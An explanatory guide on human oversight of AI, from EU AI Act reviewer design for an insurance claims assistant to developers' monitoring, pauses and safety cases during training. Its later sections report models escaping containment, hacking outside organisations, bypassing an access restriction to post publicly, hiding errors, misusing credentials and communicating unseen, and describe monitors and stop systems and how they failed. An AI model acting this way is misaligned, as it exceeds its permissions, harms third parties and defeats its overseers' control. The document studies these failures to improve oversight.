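Article 14 sets no minimum review time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. But for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

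Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, make sure its input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

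Dividing the duties this way can leave a gap in oversight. A deployer may appoint a capable overseer and then discover that the software can't reverse a payment. Or the provider may build an excellent review screen for a deployer that gives nobody time to use it. Before signing a contract, the insurer could ask the supplier to demonstrate on a trial claim how to reject a recommendation, cancel a payment, stop the assistant and retrieve the log.

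The claims assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The 2024 list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not settling household or motor claims. The insurer can still use Article 14 as a design brief, and the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates.

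| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education or access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives designers less time than it seems to. A provider that needs 18 months to develop a product for December 2027 had to begin in June 2026, before the delay took effect.

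Providers also lack a finished standard to work from. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. In February 2026, VDE still expected EN 18229-1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft of Part 1 that CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May covers only logging, and human oversight is now in Part 3, EN 18229-3. DIN published the German edition of that draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October.

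The final version of Part 3 could follow quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry. If Part 3 skips the vote, the standards bodies will address the comments only in the next version. The European Commission announced the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

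A designer can already use the draft's table of contents as an agenda. DIN lists separate sections on how quickly a person must react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as three different functions. An insurer's software with a single "reject" button may provide only one of them.

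### What reviewers do when the job is unclear

Reviewers may have buttons and permissions but still not know how to spend their time. In Faas and colleagues' workshops on AI grading, all four groups began by regrading the student tests themselves. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one participant said. Some participants felt bored or useless.

Each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants did the checking, wrote down how they had approached it and worked out what support they needed. In the second, they built a paper model of the screen they would have liked. Three researchers then analysed the recordings for common themes.

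After the first attempt, participants preferred to check only some of the tests. They suggested checking unusual answers, tests with zero or full marks, and tests that students had narrowly failed. Some also suggested the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, which should worry an employer that lets reviewers pick their own cases. One participant looked for marks that students didn't deserve and felt bad about taking them away. Claims reviewers might similarly find it easier to correct an underpayment than an overpayment.

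The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful and have contact with other people. One blamed the regrading on the layout, which made the answers look like an exam and brought back old habits. Two groups therefore left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and had only one button to finish the whole task. That design could suit a human on the loop, but a human in the loop has to approve each refusal, so the insurer needs a different screen for each arrangement.

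Other ideas were meant to give reviewers company. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, and another drew a penguin that danced when a student answered well. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may make reviewers more biased or too reliant on it. A third group proposed a "Board of Shame" where reviewers could share strange answers. For the insurer, a shared list of odd claims might be more useful than a friendly chatbot, because reviewers could notice when several of them had seen the same mistake.

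Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, a model of good work from organisational psychology, to produce twelve points for designers to consider. Under SMART, good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The twelve points can conflict. For example, showing reviewers how many cases they haven't checked gives them feedback, but it may also overwhelm them or tempt them to check everything again.

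The workshops are better evidence of how the work feels than of how well people do it, because the analysis covers participants' experiences and preferences, not how many grading errors they caught. Twenty minutes with printed tests also can't show how people do the work after six months. Still, boredom can make oversight fail in ways a designer might not expect. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

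### Why the reviewer needs an overseer too

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, uses control theory to describe the reviewer's job. In a control loop, a controller acts on a system, measures the result and adjusts. At a hotel chain, the controller might be a pricing model and the staff who use it, and the measurements are bookings and revenue. The reviewer works outside this loop and can correct or replace the controller when the loop as a whole goes wrong.

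On this view, a reviewer who approves each claim is part of the controller, not an overseer. This definition of oversight is narrower than that of Gaube and colleagues, who include case-by-case checking. Whichever definition a company prefers, someone else has to measure how well the reviewers and the assistant perform together, because reviewers get tired and may come to share the assistant's mistakes. Salgado-Criado considers it a fundamental flaw to put a person in the loop and make that person answerable for everything the loop does.

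The study also draws on roughly hour-long interviews with ten managers in Spain, held between March and May 2023. They worked in airlines, hotels, banking and retail, and used AI for tasks such as pricing and risk management. Salgado-Criado found that the right form of oversight depended on how much a decision mattered, whether it could be reversed and how fast the system operated. With slow systems, managers could watch a dashboard and adjust settings by hand. Fast systems needed automatic alarms and containment first, then redesign by people.

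Several managers wanted to change a model's objective as well as correct single outputs. A retailer's data science director said its pricing algorithm maximised profit margins even when shops needed to clear old stock. For the insurer, this suggests giving the head of claims a few settings to change without asking the supplier, such as the amount above which a claim goes to a reviewer.

The interviews also show why overseers need to know the business. A bank's software classified a customer's sarcastic "You must be proud of what you just did" as joyful, although the bank was about to lose the customer. Salgado-Criado recommends training overseers in simulations based on past events, as the nuclear industry does, and letting reviewers and overseers swap roles. Ten interviews can't show whether these measures work, and only the bank managers reported responsibility for systems that would count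 as high-risk under the AI Act.

### Showing evidence for and against an output

BCG proposes that an AI system should show reviewers the evidence against its answer as well as the evidence for it. If the system recommends refusing a water damage claim because a pipe leaked slowly for years, the screen might show the plumber's note about old corrosion next to a photograph of a freshly burst joint. The reviewer then has to judge what caused the damage, rather than just approve a conclusion after seeing only the note.

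Gaube and colleagues cite a related idea by Tim Miller, one of the framework's lead authors. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argues that a system should help people weigh competing hypotheses instead of recommending one and defending it.

Experiments on ordinary explanations suggest that more information may not help reviewers. Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations have limited effect and don't guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. In one experiment they cite, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task. In another, from 2023, physicians who reviewed X-rays but weren't specialists in the task benefited from correct advice with explanations. Neither result settles whether BCG's proposal works, because explaining advice is different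 from presenting the case against it.

The proposal could fail in several ways. A language model can produce an objection to almost any answer, and reviewers may learn to skip objections that are usually weak. If the assistant has misread an invoice, it may repeat the mistake in its arguments both for and against the recommendation. The insurer could reduce these problems by showing passages from the original documents instead of the assistant's arguments, and only when something in the file conflicts with the recommendation. Reading both sides also takes time, and an extra minute on each of 1,000 claims adds about 17 hours of work a day, or three more reviewers.

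### The Dagstuhl template for the claims assistant

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing down an oversight design so that other people can check it. The template first describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. It then covers the oversight itself, with separate entries for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. A team completes only the parts that are relevant to its role and can change the suggested headings. A short version for the insurer might begin like this:

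| Part | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Settle household and motor claims under 5,000 euros. Main harms: refusing or underpaying a valid claim |
| AI system | Reads claim files and recommends paying, reducing or refusing, 10,000 times a day. Often misreads handwritten invoices |
| People | Reviewers see the riskiest 1,000 claims a day. The other recommendations take effect without review |
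| Organisation | The head of claims owns the outcome. Handlers deal with injuries, suspected fraud and complaints |

The oversight entries might look like this. (The thresholds are invented.)

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Experienced claims adjusters | Head of claims, with a data analyst | Compliance officer |
| Monitor | Each risky claim, beside its documents | Weekly error rate in a random sample of unreviewed claims | Complaints and logs, every quarter |
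| Assess risk | Is the payment wrong by more than 50 euros? | Is the error rate above 4%? | Does a pattern break the law or a contract? |
| Decide | The reviewer alone; two reviewers for refusals over 2,000 euros | Head of claims, within one working day | Compliance officer, without needing the head of claims to agree |
| Intervene | Correct or reject the recommendation, or ask for more documents | Send a type of claim back to handlers, or stop the assistant | Order a stop, or have past claims reopened |

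The table shows a gap on Sundays, when the assistant works but none of the people listed do. The insurer can pay for weekend cover or have the assistant hold Sunday's recommendations until Monday, but it has to choose before the developers finish the payment system.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The completed template for that case instructed overseers to intervene according to their training, their duties and their "own discretion", which is too vague for them to know when to stop the system. The researchers found the template useful in all four fields, but they had designed it themselves and did not measure whether it prevents harm.

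### Testing reviewers before release

Testing reviewers shows whether they can do the job that a completed template describes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that overseers know about automation bias, have had adequate training and have a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while someone measures whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

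The checklist takes little effort, but an arrangement can pass it and still prevent very little. Tests take more effort and require people who know how to run studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and someone has to decide whether to repeat the test after each update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That rule would miss the dangerous case in which an arrangement clearly passes the checklist but its reviewers catch almost nothing.

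The insurer could test two versions of the screen with ten reviewers. The first version shows the recommendation, with the documents one click away. The second shows the documents beside a blank field, and reveals the assistant's figure only after the reviewer has entered an estimate. Each reviewer checks 40 old claims with each version. Ten of the 40 contain a seeded error, a mistake the insurer has planted, which matches the share of wrong claims in the riskiest tenth of the real work. Half the reviewers start with each version, so that practice doesn't favour either. At three minutes a claim, the test takes 40 hours of reviewers' time, or 1,600 euros at 40 euros an hour, plus the work of preparing the claims.

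The table shows possible results. The last row is a comparison with people who reject a quarter of the claims at random.

| | Errors caught, out of 100 | Correct recommendations rejected, out of 300 | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents one click away | 55 | 15 | 17.5% |
| Documents visible, own estimate first | 80 | 18 | 24.5% |
| Random rejection | 25 | 75 | 25% |

Both screens would score the same on the checklist, because their reviewers have the same training, warning about automation bias and stop button. In use, with 250 errors among the 1,000 riskiest claims, reviewers would let about 112 through with the first screen and 50 with the second. The rejection rate alone would be misleading, because rejecting at random would produce about the same rate as using the better screen.

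The better screen may also be slower. If it raises the average review time from three minutes to four, the insurer needs 12 reviewers instead of nine, and the three extra people help stop about 62 more errors a day. The insurer can weigh that cost before release, and it should decide before the test what result would be good enough.

The choice of errors affects the result as much as the number of errors. Reviewers may catch nearly every wrong sum and miss most misread policy clauses, so the insurer should test several kinds of error and report the results for each. The best test errors are mistakes the prototype made on old claims. With 100 chances to catch an error and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and it is wider if all ten reviewers see the same ten errors. Reviewers will probably also do better in the test than in daily work, because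 they know they are being tested and haven't yet spent months approving claims.

Some failures are difficult to seed because people disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that can't all hold at once. The insurer can instead show different reviewers the same claim in fluent and in broken German and compare what they do.

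The stop function needs its own test. On an ordinary working day, a manager can announce without warning that the assistant is refusing valid claims in a trial system, then time how long it keeps issuing recommendations. The exercise should continue until handlers have picked up the waiting claims, because stopping the assistant isn't safe if nobody works through its queue.

### When people can't oversee the task

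Some tasks are unsuitable for human oversight, and no screen or training will change that. A system may act within a fraction of a second, or make more decisions than any affordable staff could read. Errors may be so rare that a person watches for weeks without seeing one, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. The system may also be better at the task than the person who is supposed to correct it.

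Salgado-Criado asks why another machine shouldn't do the overseeing in that situation, and cites nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island to show what can go wrong when operators misread automated systems. Yet a person held the oversight role in every case the managers described, mainly because someone had to be accountable. Accountability is a good reason to name an owner for the system but a poor reason to have someone review decisions they can't judge, because naming a person to blame doesn't stop the harm.

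A designer can first try to change the task until people can oversee it. The insurer, for example, can hold payments until the evening or give the assistant fewer types of claim. If the system's main purpose is speed, people can set limits beforehand and let the software enforce them. An insurer that wants to pay windscreen claims instantly could limit its losses by capping each payment at 500 euros and the total at 20,000 euros an hour. Once the assistant reaches the hourly cap, it stops until a person has checked the payments. These caps don't help people whose claims the assistant wrongly refuses, so refusals should still wait for a reviewer.

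A second AI system can check far more outputs than people can, but its value depends on whether it misses different errors than the reviewers do. If the reviewers and the checking system each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%, but if they miss the same errors, they catch only 80%. The insurer can check whether their misses overlap by giving the checking system the same seeded errors as the reviewers. People would then oversee the limits, samples and error rates instead of individual decisions.

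None of this is enough if a single wrong action could do severe, irreversible harm that no one could stop in time and no limit would contain. Gaube and colleagues point out that scholars have questioned whether meaningful human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible. For a task like that, the designer's job is to advise against using AI, early enough that the organisation can still choose another way of working.

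## Overseeing models during training and internal use

An insurer can test its claims assistant on old files, where a mistake hurts nobody, but the company that trains the underlying model can't always separate testing from real action. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In many of these tasks the model uses tools to run programs it has written, search for information or operate other software, so it can damage real systems months before a customer uses it.

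A release gate is a point where named people must approve a system before it moves to the next stage. If a developer's only gate comes just before public release, nobody has to approve what the model does in training or what it can access when staff start using it in their own work.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A check before public release therefore could not have stopped it.

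Other developers had similar incidents. Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its agents had left a test environment and hacked three organisations.

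According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strictly controlling models during research. First, the models have not finished their safety training. Second, researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes math problem. Third, models in training take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

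Internal use carries a different risk. A model that OpenAI employees use for real work can access the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, while a customer's chatbot normally can't access its developer's systems. A mistake by the internal model could affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its other models.

### The July report on staff use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how a limited group of staff used a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While staff were using it, it did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, even though OpenAI was monitoring its use.

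In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only in OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest rules called for a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model got past a restriction on outside access and posted there. The leak was fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. The company quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it.

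Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction, but this model kept trying for about an hour until it succeeded, so a test made of short tasks would probably have missed the problem. OpenAI's controls also checked actions one at a time, but sometimes the problem was a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused staff access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

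With the change, testing of long sessions and monitoring of them as a whole began before wider use. When the monitor pauses a session, the employee using the model decides whether to continue. This is practical because the employee knows what the task requires, but the employee also wants the task finished and so has a reason to treat the alert as a false alarm. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August for training and testing, other people make that decision.

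### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Critical is the top level in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The policy bars deployment of a model at the level below, High, until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

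Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the causes. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety.

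Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. So the people who decide whether to pause are mostly those whose plans a pause would delay.

The pause gave OpenAI time to extend its monitoring. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. An outside test found a larger gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began.

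The August rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. For Astra, they require monitoring for any use with tools. Automated detectors check the model's activity continuously and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

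The second half-hour is the best part of the design, because doubt leads to a pause. In many workplaces, the person who wants to stop a system has to prove something is wrong while it keeps running.

### What monitoring and pauses cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference, which means running a model to produce outputs. A training run also uses computing to update the model, so monitoring adds less than 20% to the run's total.

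As an invented example, suppose a run uses $50,000 of computing an hour, or $8.4 million a week, with 60% of that spent on inference. Twice a week, a false alarm stops the whole run for an hour.

| Measure | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for a week | 20% of 60% of 8.4 million | About 1 million dollars |
| Two one-hour pauses a week | 2 × 50,000 | 100,000 dollars |
| A complete two-week stop | 2 × 8.4 million | 16.8 million dollars |

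Pausing whenever staff are in doubt costs a tenth as much as the monitoring, provided false alarms are rare and the run restarts easily. A full two-week stop costs about as much as 17 weeks of monitoring, though a company can use the idle chips for other work. The table leaves out the risk of falling behind competitors, who keep training during the delay.

Investigating incidents also costs money. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face hack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass its monitoring costs directly on to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

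Spending on monitoring is worthwhile only if the monitor can recognise a problem. OpenAI's monitor examines both a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. Forlini points to research, including some by Anthropic, showing that this written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in it.

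### The stop that failed in September

Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, all six involved unreleased models in training or evaluation, and the behaviour included hiding errors and misusing credentials.

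Four days later, a research model contacted an outside chatbot while working on a question in a training environment that should have been offline. TechSpot gives the times from OpenAI's incident report.

| Step | August rule | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes after the system picks up a concern | Within 15 minutes |
| A person acknowledges it | No separate limit | 3 minutes later |
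| The activity stops | Within 30 more minutes, unless staff find a false alarm | About 2.5 hours later, by hand |

The monitor raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen. Under the August rule, staff would have had to stop the run about two hours sooner. A person saw the alert almost at once, so the software was not the only failure. That person may not have checked whether the run had stopped because they expected it to stop by itself, which would be a form of automation bias.

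OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools from 20 September to 1 October. It planned to resume only after checking its fixes and running more adversarial tests, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one. According to 日本時事新聞, it also added blocks in two independent layers.

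When OpenAI paused training in September, it put containment testing before further training. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI set this condition and also judged whether it had met it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central stop system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The output also stops if the system itself fails. The system works on the computers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their programs.

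Suppose 10,000 agents each take one action a minute. They would take 1.5 million actions during a 2.5-hour shutdown and fewer than 6,000 during a 35-second one. If staff first spend half an hour deciding whether an alert is real, the agents take another 300,000. Once the shutdown is fast, most of the remaining delay comes from detection and human judgement, so making it faster would help very little. For the most serious alerts, a developer could pause the agents before investigating.

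### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting safety before training continues. The guidelines draw on the safety case, a tool from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

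Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. AISI, a British government institute that tests advanced AI, uses a definition that covers a "training or deployment context". Under AISI's definition, a developer may have to make a safety case before continuing a training run, even if it never intends to sell the resulting model.

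OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes the second view, that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. These were recommendations in September, when OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would turn the practices into rules.

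A safety case for a training run might claim that staff can stop the run within five minutes. It would cite a recent drill as evidence and list the changes that would make the drill out of date, such as a move to new computers. A drill before 20 September might well have shown that the automatic stop didn't work. Without the drill, even a long and well-written safety case could have included the same claim when it was false.

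### Three stages since November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, combines these changes in one scheme. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
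| Research | In isolated environments, with training cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet and company systems | The model's own training to behave as intended, filters that block dangerous uses, and monitoring |
| Release | With customers | The same training and filters, plus investigations of misuse |

OpenAI tightened its requirements in response to the Hugging Face incident and moved some of them earlier, mainly the first review. Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI now tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past coding work. The model also gets the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. By default, employees using OpenAI's coding assistant must also use a tool that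 checks the assistant's actions and sends risky ones back to the employee. OpenAI monitors all staff use of its frontier models.

The review before staff use may matter more than the review before release. OpenAI isolates models during training because, in its view, research is not yet advanced enough for a developer to rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm. Letting staff use the model removes most of that isolation. By the time of release, the model has at least been used for a while by people who could watch it and withdraw it.

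If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back a release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The word "may" allows a busy company to move a model to the next stage without involving the group. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the board committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases. On safety matters, the committee's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That makes the committee the most independent of the three bodies, but it is also the furthest from daily work and usually won't hear of an alert before a half-hour deadline passes.

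Under the scheme, any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. Publication is useful to deployers. An insurer that rents the model, for example, can't observe its supplier's staff, so it learns about failures in internal use only if the supplier discloses them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable (quoted in Reece (2026), *Today's AI safety posts*). The delay is meant to stop a new model from immediately improving its successor and to give researchers time to study it.

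In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews, which it had previously carried out before public launches, to large internal deployments of models that reach certain capability levels in machine learning research. A company using this approach has to produce an argument about risk before many of its staff use a model, but only if its tests show that the model has reached one of those levels.

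A waiting period is easy to verify, because anyone with the records can compare two dates. But it can end after 14 days even if the researchers have found nothing reassuring, and staff can still use the model for other work. A safety case requires evidence, but people can disagree about whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's first review doesn't depend on a capability threshold, so it should catch a model whose abilities the tests have underestimated. A developer could combine these rules, for example by ending the waiting period only when reviewers have approved the model.

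Anthropic also plans to check a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses in post-training against its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. This oversight comes even earlier, since a badly chosen reward can teach a model the wrong behaviour before anyone uses it. Anthropic will start with its main models and intends to add internal models in high-stakes use later. That order is understandable, but the Hugging Face incident came mainly from a model outside the main product line.

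In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's own agents hacked three organisations, which is a reason to doubt this claim.

Policies that cover more than a model's release are not new. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison from 2025, listed evaluations during training and conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. OpenAI had such a policy too, but in July it lacked monitoring that covered every risky run, and in September it lacked a stop that worked.

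### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

Two sets of rules also cover part of this period. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (TensorFeed). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The table gives the main requirements for large developers.

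| | Before release | Development and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model by the time of release | Cover risks from internal use in the framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of them |
| EU Code | Assess the model's systemic risks fully, decide whether they are acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office | Carry out lighter evaluations at points in development that the company chooses |

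Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require a developer to get a regulator's permission before staff use a model. SB 53 goes further on internal use because it names such use as a source of risk. The EU duties mainly concern placing a model on the market, so most of them may not apply to a research model that never leaves the company.

Before deploying a model under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is acceptable, the company may also approve continued development and internal use. It records why it accepts the risk and what could make that reasoning fail. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.

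OpenAI's framework applies to internal use only "in some cases", and in those cases it covers the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 lists that risk as one example of the dangers of internal use, so OpenAI's wording appears narrower than the law's.

The legal definitions also set a very high threshold for harm. The framework describes severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage from a single incident. A model that posts a result on a public website does far less harm than that, but OpenAI learned from the incident about a kind of behaviour that could do much more damage elsewhere. A company that managed only the risks in the legal definitions could ignore most such warning signs.

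Updates under the EU rules may also be too slow. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need revising. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities. But OpenAI announced major changes to its safeguards in four different months between July and November 2026.

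### Learning from limited use or asking for proof first

In its July report, OpenAI cited the failures in staff use as a reason for what it calls iterative deployment. No fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should give a few people access, watch closely, fix what goes wrong and then widen access. This resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are quick and cheap to correct.

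Some arithmetic supports OpenAI's point. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 10,000. A developer that tests 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. In general, if a developer runs n test sessions without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

3 ÷ n.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 sessions would take about 30,000 sessions without a failure. Longer sessions require more testing time, so a model that works for ten hours at a time would have to run for 300,000 hours. The result holds only if the test sessions resemble real use.

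Suppose 500 employees each start four sessions a day. With 2,000 sessions a day, the failure will occur about once every five days. If the monitor catches 80% of failures in time, one gets through about every 25 days. Learning how the model behaves justifies that rate if the failure is an unwanted post on a public website, but not if it is an attack on a hospital's computers, even though the developer would gain an excellent new test. Expected harm matters here as it does in the insurer's break-even calculation, except that most of the victims would be outside the company and have no say in the experiment.

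The argument for limited use also assumes that staff would notice a failure and could undo it. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly but couldn't undo its effects. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had exchanged messages for months without the company's knowledge, according to Forlini. A developer learns little from limited use about failures that its monitoring misses.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that asking for proof of safety first is difficult because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Judgements about such cases would be unprincipled and controversial, and with strong pressure to continue, companies might carry on as before with a stamp of approval. Westover also objects that a check on deployment comes too late, like a driver planning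 to brake only near the edge of a cliff.

The first objection applies in full to OpenAI's September guidelines, but the second is weaker against them because they put the documentation before further training. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* adds that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Trying to write one made Clymer notice, for example, that a failure can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. A developer can get this benefit without treating the finished document as proof that the system is safe.

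Competition makes a high standard harder to keep. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. In late November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. It wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the limit would be or what would count as passing the check.

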